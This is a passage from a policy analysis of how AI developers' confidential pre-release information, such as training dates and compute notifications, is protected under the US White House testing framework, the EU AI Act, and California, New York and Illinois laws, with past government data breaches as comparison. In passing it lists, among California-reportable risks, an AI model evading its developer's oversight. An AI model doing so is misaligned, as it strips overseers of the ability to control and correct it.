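The framework also may not be fully voluntary, since the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. A legal note on Mondaq also suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice. If so, developers face much of the pressure of the 2024 survey without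 the protection of section 705(d).

### How the White House guarded the framework

Some of the administration's plans became public before Trump signed the order. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described discussions in the National Cyber Director's office about having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. According to the Mondaq note, officials had also considered a 90-day review period before settling on 30 days, but the note does not explain how this became known. These disclosures concerned the government's own plans and are not evidence that a developer's plans leaked.

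After the order, the White House tried to reduce what CAISI made public. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also told CAISI to remove its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Removing it could hide very little, because a press-release service had reprinted the full text and news outlets had covered it. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so officials continued to learn about unreleased models while the public stopped receiving the results.

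Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that these companies had not yet seen the details. This may refer to the final version, which White House staff presented at a meeting that day. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies also attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Forlini could not establish whether the text was final, but the government later dated it to 31 July.

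The ban on scans and photographs did not keep the contents secret. Sources told Axios that the final text had no process for companies to report incidents to the public. Two people at the meeting told Yicai that the government would not, for now, ask to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. People without a copy will find it harder to leak a document word for word, but they can still repeat what they remember. Such a ban would protect a training plan even less, because the plan's most valuable detail may be a single date.

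### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the White House had. On 1 September, it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments in federal court in Washington.

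On 15 September, in a joint report to the court, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, documents identifying the trusted partners, records of the legal authority, and the terms on which AI companies join Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

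In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 60 pages in the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and privileges for internal advice and discussion |
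| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileges for internal advice and discussion |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 Act, and confidential commercial information |

The government listed no record of Gold Eagle's terms. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

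The national security claim for the framework is questionable because FOIA's exemption covers only classified information, and the order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about publication on 3 August, a White House official replied that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. This suggests that the framework was unclassified at the time, though the official may have been speaking generally. Officials may also have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request.

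The claim of privilege is also weaker for the framework than for the draft order. Courts usually protect the discussions that lead to a policy more strongly than the policy itself, and the White House had already shown the framework to more than ten companies. The 2015 Act, which encourages companies to share information about cyber threats, might cover the parts of the framework that deal with such information, but it is less obvious why it would cover all seven pages.

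The 28 messages matter most to developers. The government said it had identified the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, which means a White House office holds lists of AI companies' customers. The first message may concern OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to its trusted partners, although the government did not name the developers. The message is dated the day before that release, and OpenAI said at the time that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

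There is a strong case for keeping these lists secret. A competitor could use them to approach a developer's best customers. An attacker could learn which organisations had early access to a model that was good at hacking, and try to reach the model through the least secure of them. Yet nearly all the messages were sent by email, which several commenters had objected to when BIS proposed it in 2024. The public does not know whether officials encrypted the emails.

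Future requests may fail before exemptions are even considered, because FOIA may not apply at all. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* argued in 2021 that FOIA does not cover the National Cyber Director's office, because the director only advises the president and has no independent legal authority. In late November 2026 the White House announced that it would reorganise its cyber teams, including the office, under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that the National Security Council is not subject to FOIA. If the same applied to the reorganised office, developers' reports would be harder for requesters to obtain, but outsiders would also be less likely to learn how officials handle them.

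### Secret rules and secret company data

Critics of the framework mostly want to see its rules, which the government could share without revealing what companies have told it. Allen argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Yicai reports that five Democratic senators also asked the White House for its criteria. Companies that were not invited to the August meeting have a more practical complaint, since they may have to decide whether to join the process without having seen its terms.

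The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two examples of how officials could abuse secret rules. They could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor his family had invested in release its own. Both examples are hypothetical, and the institute strongly opposes the administration. But the opportunity for misuse is real, because the officials who review models may know several competitors' plans at once.

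OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 shows how much officials can now know about a model before its general release. The company said publicly that it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government, and that it was starting with a limited release at the government's request. The date of the general release then depended partly on officials for nearly two weeks. An official could have known about the decision, or even influenced it, and bet on the date without needing a leaked plan.

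The best argument for secrecy is that a developer with the benchmark questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn from them which hacking abilities worried the NSA. A Semafor columnist adds that early access gives the US government a head start on new capabilities, which could be valuable for attack and defence and which it would want to keep private. But the columnist also criticises the secret process, pointing out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

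This justifies a classified benchmark, but not secret rules for handling company information. Officials could publish who may read a developer's plans, what they may use them for and when they must delete them, without revealing a test question or a training date. BIS's rule on the confidentiality of survey answers is already public. The government also treats the two kinds of secret differently in its own index, where it claims commercial confidentiality for the messages based on customer lists but not for the framework.

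Publishing the framework would help developers as well as the public. At present, if an official passes a training date to another agency, the developer may be unable to tell whether the official has broken the rules. Officials could black out details that should probably stay secret, such as how an agency's systems detect intruders.

### New recipients inside and outside government

Since the summer, the administration has also been changing who runs the testing process. By October it had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported plans to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center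 for AI safety* described an informal version of this arrangement, citing two former officials. The centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research.

Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that the administration then replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Davies is a former cybersecurity executive and may well tighten the office's security. But developers signed their agreements with a unit of the Commerce Department, and may not have expected its staff to report to political advisers in the White House. Unless their contracts limit sharing information with those advisers, developers may be unable to prevent it and may not hear about it.

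Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the six companies are to monitor their models' capabilities during training and after release, and an external auditor from outside government is to check that the monitoring works. An auditor who did this properly would probably learn of a model months before the public. After meeting the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by then.

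Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can presumably choose its own. If several chose the same firm, its files would contain the plans of competing developers, much as BIS's mailbox would have. The firm's staff, like most government contractors, would normally fall outside the Trade Secrets Act, so developers would rely mainly on their contracts with the firm. Developers could negotiate those contracts, as Anthropic did with METR, and reject an auditor with poor security.

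How much of this information reaches the government depends on how officials enforce the accord. The accord creates no new legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reported. If officials ask to see the auditors' reports, details of unreleased models will enter government files by another route, possibly without the framework's protections. If they accept the companies' word, the government will learn nothing new, even though more people will know the developers' plans.

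## Confidential reports to the European Union and to US states

The laws under which developers report to the European Union, California, New York and Illinois are public, unlike the terms of the testing framework, which companies not invited to the White House's August meeting could not read. The reports are confidential. Only the EU rules are designed to notify officials of a model before its developer has trained it. The state laws mostly concern models that already exist, so a leak from a state would usually come too late to reveal a training date in advance, though it could expose a model the public has not heard of.

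### The EU's two-week deadline

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the threshold BIS proposed. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met".

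Recital 112, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act, gives the reason for the second trigger. Training takes a lot of planning, and developers have to set aside computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should therefore estimate the total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks.

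This rule can give earlier notice than the BIS proposal would have. Suppose a company decides on 15 March 2027 to start a run of 5 × 10^27 operations on 1 September. It would have to notify the Commission by 29 March, 156 days before training, while the BIS deadline would have been 15 April. The difference is much larger for late decisions. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 10 May would have to notify the Commission by 4 May, but could have waited until 15 July under the BIS schedule. MIRI had warned that companies might start risky runs just after a quarterly report, but the EU rule has no quarterly schedule for them to take advantage of.

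A company has some control over when it "knows", which weakens the rule. If it put off its formal estimate until 31 August, it could argue that the deadline was 14 September, almost two weeks into training. If it ignored the guidelines and waited for the model to meet the threshold, it would gain only one more day, because a cluster performing 4 × 10^20 useful operations per second passes 10^25 in about seven hours. The Commission would probably reply that a company that has reserved a million chips for five months already knows what it will do. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

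A company might also argue that it has no duty to notify because it does not plan to offer the model in Europe. The duty applies to companies that place a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, placing a model on the market can include using it internally if the use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that wanted a model only to speed up its own research in California would have a better argument for not notifying.

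### What the notification contains

A notification can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should include the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer estimated it. It need not include a start date, a location or a description of the developer's security. This is a good example of data minimisation, although the description of the method could reveal more than it seems to.

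The guidelines offer two methods for estimating compute. The hardware-based approach uses the same formula as the earlier estimates of training time, so a developer that showed its calculation would reveal the length of the run and how well its engineers use their chips. The architecture-based approach uses the model's size and the amount of data, typically multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of fragments of text in the training data. Five trillion parameters and about 167 trillion fragments would give the example run's 5 × 10^27 operations. This calculation doesn't involve time, so a developer worried about leaks could use it to keep the schedule out of the file, though it would have to reveal the model's planned size instead.

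Some companies will send much more. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt from the extra duties because, despite its compute, it will not match the most advanced models. The guidelines call for such a developer to include any forecasts of test scores, and strongly recommend adding details such as the model's architecture, the number of training examples and the training techniques. The leading companies could hardly make this argument, but a company a year behind them could, because the standard rises as the best models improve. The Commission may therefore receive its most detailed advance reports about models less capable than the leaders'.

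Anyone who saw a new Article 52 notification would also know that the company planned a new large training run rather than an upgrade to an existing model, which may be more valuable to a competitor than the compute figure. The Commission treats any further work by the same developer after the main training run as part of the same model's life, so a company could improve a model through post-training for a year without sending another notification.

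### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. When it opened for signature in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still send the Article 52 notification, but they can choose how to show that they meet their other duties.

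The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes what signatories send to the AI Office. The table combines the overview's deadlines with those in the Act.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notification | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Planned compute, and possibly the length of the run |
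| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the developer confirming it | When the developer expects its models to reach a new level of risk |
| Model report | Before release | Risks, test results and safeguards, and that a release is probably near |
| Technical documentation | On request | Architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use |

The framework is the company's general plan for managing severe risks. A signatory must confirm it within four weeks of its Article 52 notification and at least two weeks before release. In the example above, the company would confirm it by 26 April 2027 and give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 3 May, 121 days before training starts. A company that already had a framework would have sent it earlier.

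The framework has to include a forecast of when the company's models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, with the reasons and assumptions behind it. For example, a company might expect its first model that could give serious help to an amateur bioweapons maker in the second half of 2028. This forecast would stay useful to an intelligence service for longer than a start date, because it describes the company's path over several models. The company has to review the framework at least once a year after release, so an intruder with continuing access could see whether the forecast had changed.

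The AI Office therefore receives a general forecast under the code and a compute figure for a particular run in the notification. Together these reveal more than either would alone, so an official who stored them in the same folder would make it easier for a thief to work out which run the company expected to be dangerous.

### How Article 78 protects the reports

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. This wording is broad enough to cover consultants and outside laboratories. The article specifically protects trade secrets, confidential business information, source code and national security interests. It makes an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law allows, such as a whistleblower revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

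Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces a paragraph of Article 55 that expressly applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to information obtained under Article 55, including trade secrets. Article 52 has no such paragraph. The omission probably doesn't affect training notifications, because Article 78 covers anything the authorities obtain while carrying out their tasks.

Article 78(2) has three requirements that the main US confidentiality laws lack. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers. They must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. They must also delete the data as soon as they no longer need them for the original purpose. If the Commission had run the 2024 BIS survey, the deletion rule would have required it to decide by now whether it still needed the answers.

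How well these duties work depends on how the Commission interprets them. The Act sets no deadline for deleting a notification, and officials could say that they need old compute figures to check new forecasts. The Act also does not require encryption or a particular security level, although a separate 2023 EU regulation requires EU institutions to manage their cybersecurity risks. Developers can't see whether the AI Office meets these standards, and intruders have broken into EU systems before.

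Article 78 lets officials share reports widely. It does not limit the exchange of information between the Commission and the member states under the Act's other rules, and according to the FAQ, national authorities can ask the AI Office to request a developer's documentation for them. The Commission and member states may also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if sharing is necessary and an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. The developer cannot veto any of this sharing. A training plan sent to the Commission could in principle reach several national governments, each with its own computer systems and staff.

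The Act contains no criminal penalty for an official who breaks Article 78. The EU treaties forbid officials to disclose business information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave, and the Commission can discipline them. Companies may have a better claim for damages than in the United States, because the treaties make the EU liable for harm its institutions cause. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held the Commission partly liable to an informant, Stanley Adams, after it gave his former employer documents that helped the company identify him. A developer whose plans were stolen by hackers would have a harder case, since it would have to show that the Commission's security fell seriously short, but it could cite the security duty in Article 78.

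### When Article 78 began to apply

Secondary accounts give different dates for Article 78, probably because most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), by the German occupational safety body KAN, lists Article 78 and the chapter on general-purpose models among the exceptions to that date. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) gives the date for that group as 2 August 2025. The confidentiality rules therefore began to apply on the same day as the duty to notify, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for failing to notify.

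The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and delay some of its rules. It leaves Article 78, the notification duty and the 2025 starting date unchanged. The AI Office now supervises many AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. A new article requires the Office to share what it learns with the relevant national authorities when it monitors these systems with the help of outside experts. Officials may use what they collect under that article only for the purposes of the AI Act.

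An official who used a chatbot maker's documents to help a domestic competitor would break that limit even if nobody else saw them. The limit does not expressly cover Article 52 notifications, though it would be at least as valuable there.

### Access to the model and the Commission's file

The European Commission can also examine a model directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission request access to source code, model weights and the systems that run the model. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

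Under these rules, the Commission may require a developer to turn off logging of officials' access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes sense, since a developer that could watch the tests might learn what the Commission was worried about and adjust the model. But a company would also use those logs to find out that an official, or someone using an official's password, had copied something. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected to the draft for this reason. The trade group pointed out that the Act itself requires developers to protect their models, and suggested a controlled testing environment that would keep the tests confidential without disabling the logs. That would be safer, but if the Commission does require a company to turn off its logs, the Commission should at least log its officials'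 access itself.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. CCIA Europe wanted it to make strong security a condition of appointment and to require experts to delete the information they held when their contracts ended. CCIA Europe also worried that one expert might evaluate several competitors and leak one company's secrets to another. The final rules meet these concerns only partly. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security and consider their contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also follow Article 78's rules on cybersecurity and deletion. But the Commission can still appoint the same expert to examine two rivals, and the rules set no deletion date.

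A rival's lawyers could also see a developer's documents. If the Commission accuses company A of breaking the Act, it can see the evidence against it, which might include documents from company B. The rules allow named outside lawyers and technical experts to read documents without redactions, but they may not show them to company A or use them for anything else. An adviser who takes a job with a company in the same market within three years of the investigation must inform the Commission and give assurances about access and secrecy. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers.

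This is much more restricted than ordinary access, and the Commission would have little reason to put an unrelated company's training notification in the file. Company B should still be careful about what it volunteers, because under the final rules a company that voluntarily supplies documents for such a case agrees that the Commission may grant this access.

### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and companies a right to see documents the Commission holds, including those it received from others. Requesters don't have to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. In the example above, someone who asked for new Article 52 notifications in April 2027 could have an answer months before the run began.

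The Commission must refuse to release a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. FOIA's exemption for confidential business information has no such balancing test. A journalist could argue to the Commission that people deserve to know that a dangerous model is coming, even if the developer would lose money, but the argument would have to be specific, because a general appeal to openness is usually not enough. Public security is a better ground for withholding a description of a cluster's defences, because the Commission must refuse disclosure that would undermine it, without any balancing test.

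Article 78 does not automatically override this right of access, so the Commission and the courts would have to reconcile the two. EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of files, such as merger files, are confidential. But in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice held that the EU's medicines regulator did not have to presume this for a company's clinical study report. The company had to explain how disclosure would harm it. An AI developer could probably explain the harm from disclosing the planned compute for a training run that had not started. This would be harder for an old notification about a model that competitors had studied long ago.

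Even the existence of a notification could be informative. Regulation 1049/2001 also requires a public register of documents, with each document's subject and the date the Commission received it. Entries must not undermine the interests that the exceptions protect, so officials should not list "OpenAI, Article 52 notification, 29 March". When refusing a request, they should also not confirm that they hold a notification from a named company.

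The Act creates a similar problem with its public list of systemic-risk models. The provision, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*, requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It sets no deadline for adding a model. If officials added one as soon as they received a notification, the list would reveal a training run up to several months before it started. Readers could infer that the company had chosen its compute within roughly the previous two weeks, though not the exact date. The Commission could avoid this by adding models only once they were on the market, when the list would reveal almost nothing to competitors about timing. It should also leave out the notification date, which would show how far ahead the company plans.

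### What California receives

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new model.

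The confidential part concerns models that a company uses internally. Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. These risks include a model evading its developer's oversight while working inside the company.

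None of this requires a company to report a planned run. If the run in the example started on 1 September 2027 and lasted 145 days, it would end on 24 January 2028. If staff then began to use the model, a quarterly summary might reach California in April, about 13 months after the company notified the EU. If further training and testing took 60 to 180 days, the company would release the model between late March and late July. The summary could therefore arrive before the public knew about the model or after it was on sale.

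If an early summary leaked, competitors might learn that a company had a much stronger model than the one it sold, and an intelligence service might learn that the model was worth stealing. A trader could guess that a release was coming. But the law requires only a summary, and the developer decides how much detail to include. A careful company could describe the risk and its safeguards without mentioning the model's name, compute or release date.

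SB 53 exempts these summaries from California's Public Records Act without requiring the company to prove that disclosure would harm it. The emergency office must also protect them from unauthorised access and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. This access rule is narrower than the EU's, but SB 53 has no general duty to delete the summaries. The office is known mainly for its work on earthquakes and wildfires, but it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre.

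Different rules apply to reports of critical safety incidents, such as a serious injury after someone steals a model's weights. Developers normally have 15 days to report these, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not list the internal-use summaries among the reports they may pass on. Once a report reaches a federal agency, federal rules determine whether the public can see it.

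Section 1098 of California's Government Code also makes it a misdemeanour for a public employee to knowingly use confidential information from work for financial gain. An official who bet on a model's release after reading a summary could face charges even without telling anyone else, unlike under the Defense Production Act or the federal Trade Secrets Act.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened registration for large developers. These developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A new office in the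 state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and hold confidential material, because the RAISE Act is one of the two state laws that Charnock and colleagues list as requiring private periodic reports.

The shorter deadline will probably produce rougher reports. Three days after an incident, a company may not know which details matter, so it may send more than it would after two weeks of investigation, including facts about an unreleased model. If a company registers for the first time because it has started to train its first very large model, anyone who learns of the registration will also learn about the training run.

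New York's general public-records law exempts information from a company if its release would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position. This test resembles the one that the US Supreme Court dropped from FOIA in 2019. A developer that had to rely on this exemption would need to explain the harm. The developer can ask for protection when it submits a record, and the state must then give it a chance to object before releasing the record.

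Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety framework may need to see test results for unreleased models and plans for future ones. Most of this material can stay out of government files if the auditor reads it at the company and gives the state only conclusions.

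That arrangement leaves a state with less information to lose, but it moves part of the risk to the auditor, as the White House accord does. The developer can at least put security and deletion terms in its contract with the auditor. If records do reach the state, Illinois's public-records law exempts commercial information only if the company claimed confidentiality and disclosure would cause competitive harm.

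### Do redactions defeat transparency laws?

The state laws rely on publication as well as confidential reports, and developers can remove sensitive details from what they publish. Under SB 53, a company may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

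Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, argued that redaction rules like these could defeat the purpose of the laws. The Lawfare article examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois before any had become law. Almost any valuable information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it private, including the fact that the company is pursuing a particular capability. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea, it could lawfully remove the whole test from its published framework, and the public would be unable to judge whether the model was safe. Other companies might redact embarrassing details that are not trade secrets, because the bills had no clear process for challenging redactions.

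Hattingh proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, although they could still withhold it for security reasons. Hattingh also proposed letting the attorney general review redactions and challenge them after hearing from the company. Some laws on hazardous chemicals and fracking already work in a similar way.

Confidential reporting lets officials read some of what the public can't, but it only partly solves the problem in California. The emergency office gets summaries of internal risks, but SB 53 does not routinely give it the unredacted framework. The attorney general would probably have to seek the framework in an investigation, and might not know there was a reason to start one. Illinois's auditors could help, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise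 to resolve disputes about trade secrets.

Developers could also reply that publication can increase risk, as Anthropic argued about the details it removed from METR's report. Under the proposed exception, a company could still withhold such details if it could show that publishing them would endanger public safety, but not for commercial advantage alone. A more practical objection is that companies might write less in their frameworks. Hattingh accepts that they would keep a lot of freedom over what to include, so the change would work best if the law also specified what a framework must cover.

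The argument is much stronger for safety tests than for training plans. People outside a company cannot judge its safeguards without some account of how it tests them, but they rarely need to know when a training run will start. A state could adopt both of Hattingh's changes and still keep start dates, cluster locations and detailed forecasts confidential. But the reviewing office would receive more unredacted documents and would need the same access limits as the office that holds the internal-use summaries.

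### xAI's challenge to a California disclosure law

Trade secrets can also give a company a constitutional argument against disclosure. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* held that this can include trade secrets. The result often depends on whether the company reasonably expected secrecy when it invested in the information or handed it over. Hattingh explains that a federal appeals court went further in 2002, striking down a law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, even though no official had explicitly promised to keep them secret.

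xAI is using this argument against AB 2013, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the sources, the kinds of data and when they used them. It has no exception for trade secrets. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, divides xAI's claim into two parts. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets outright, and alternatively that it damages their value so much that the state should have to pay. It also claims that the law is too vague and violates its freedom of speech.

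Hattingh thinks the first part is unlikely to succeed, because a company can say that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries. The second part is more conventional, and a court would weigh the economic damage, the public purpose and xAI's expectations. xAI says it had no reason to expect such a law, while California can point to its long history of requiring companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products. The state's case is weaker for models released since 2022, which the law also covers, because a company can no longer avoid disclosure by staying out of the market. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

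The dispute matters for advance reports even though AB 2013 applies only to models that companies offer to the public. The dates in a published summary can show roughly how long a developer took from first using the data to releasing the model. A competitor that later obtained a leaked start date could use this history to predict the next release more precisely. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently consider publishing a summary tolerable, but its value to a rival depends partly on what other information the rival has.

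According to Hattingh, SB 53 is less exposed to a similar challenge because it deals with catastrophic risks and exempts trade secrets. That exemption could also limit what states can do later. If California promised confidentiality for years and then decided to publish old internal-use summaries, developers could cite *Monsanto* and demand compensation. The state would have a stronger legal position if it changed the rule only for future reports. Legislators who want the option to publish a report once it is no longer sensitive should say so before they collect it.

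The table compares the four regimes as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Notice before training | Recipient | Legal protection | Security duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Yes, usually: within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | European Commission, with possible sharing among national authorities | Article 78, professional secrecy, and exceptions to public access that officials may have to weigh against the public interest | Adequate and effective cybersecurity, and deletion when no longer needed |
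| California, SB 53 | No: summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Full exemption from the Public Records Act for the summaries | Need-to-know access and protection from unauthorised access |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No: private periodic reports, and incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | At least the general exemption for disclosures that would cause substantial competitive injury | Depends largely on the new office's procedures |
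| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | No: annual audits from 2028 | Independent auditor, and the state for what the auditor or developer passes on | Audit contract, and the public-records exemption for commercial information if disclosure would cause harm | Depends largely on the audit contract |

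## Intrusions into government systems that hold company information

EU and Californian laws require officials to keep AI developers' reports secure, but hackers have broken into other agencies that were also supposed to protect companies' information. There is no documented theft of a training plan, so the best guide to the risk is past intrusions into government systems that held other sensitive information, such as unpublished company results and the security plans of chemical plants.

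### Unpublished results in the SEC's filing system

Companies with shares traded in the United States file their financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through a system called EDGAR. A company can first send a test filing to check that EDGAR will accept the real one. Some companies put their actual quarterly results in these tests before announcing them to investors.

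The SEC (2019) alleges that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian, hacked into its EDGAR filing system in 2016, copied test filings and passed them to traders. Between May and October, the traders traded before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The SEC charged Ieremenko, six traders in California, Ukraine and Russia, and two companies. Two of the traders and one of the companies later settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

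The SEC discovered the intrusion in October 2016 and fixed the flaws, according to Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019). The following year, Ieremenko tried to regain access, partly by posing as a member of the SEC's security staff. An attacker could similarly have tricked AI developers by posing as BIS.

Jay Clayton became the SEC's chairman in May 2017 but did not learn of the intrusion until August, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Eval of the EDGAR Systems Governance and Incident Handling Processes*, which made 14 recommendations. In *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, Clayton (2019) described work to strengthen the SEC's defences but acknowledged that "no system can be entirely safe from a cyber intrusion".

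The SEC also reconsidered what data it needed to hold. A 2016 rule would have required investment funds to report their holdings within 30 days of the end of each month, and the SEC would have kept two of every three reports private. The SEC's *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-Port* (2019) let funds file all three reports up to 60 days after the end of the quarter. A fund could report its January holdings as late as 30 May instead of 2 March, by which time they would be much less useful to a thief. Funds still had to have the figures ready within 30 days in case the SEC asked for them. The SEC had already stopped asking for social security numbers and dates of birth on some forms.

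An agency that delayed an advance report in the same way would lose the notice it wanted. But it could copy the other part of the SEC's change and leave the details with the developer until officials needed them. This would matter even more for a training plan than for company results, because the EDGAR traders had only a short time to act before each announcement, while a thief might have a developer's plan for months before training began.

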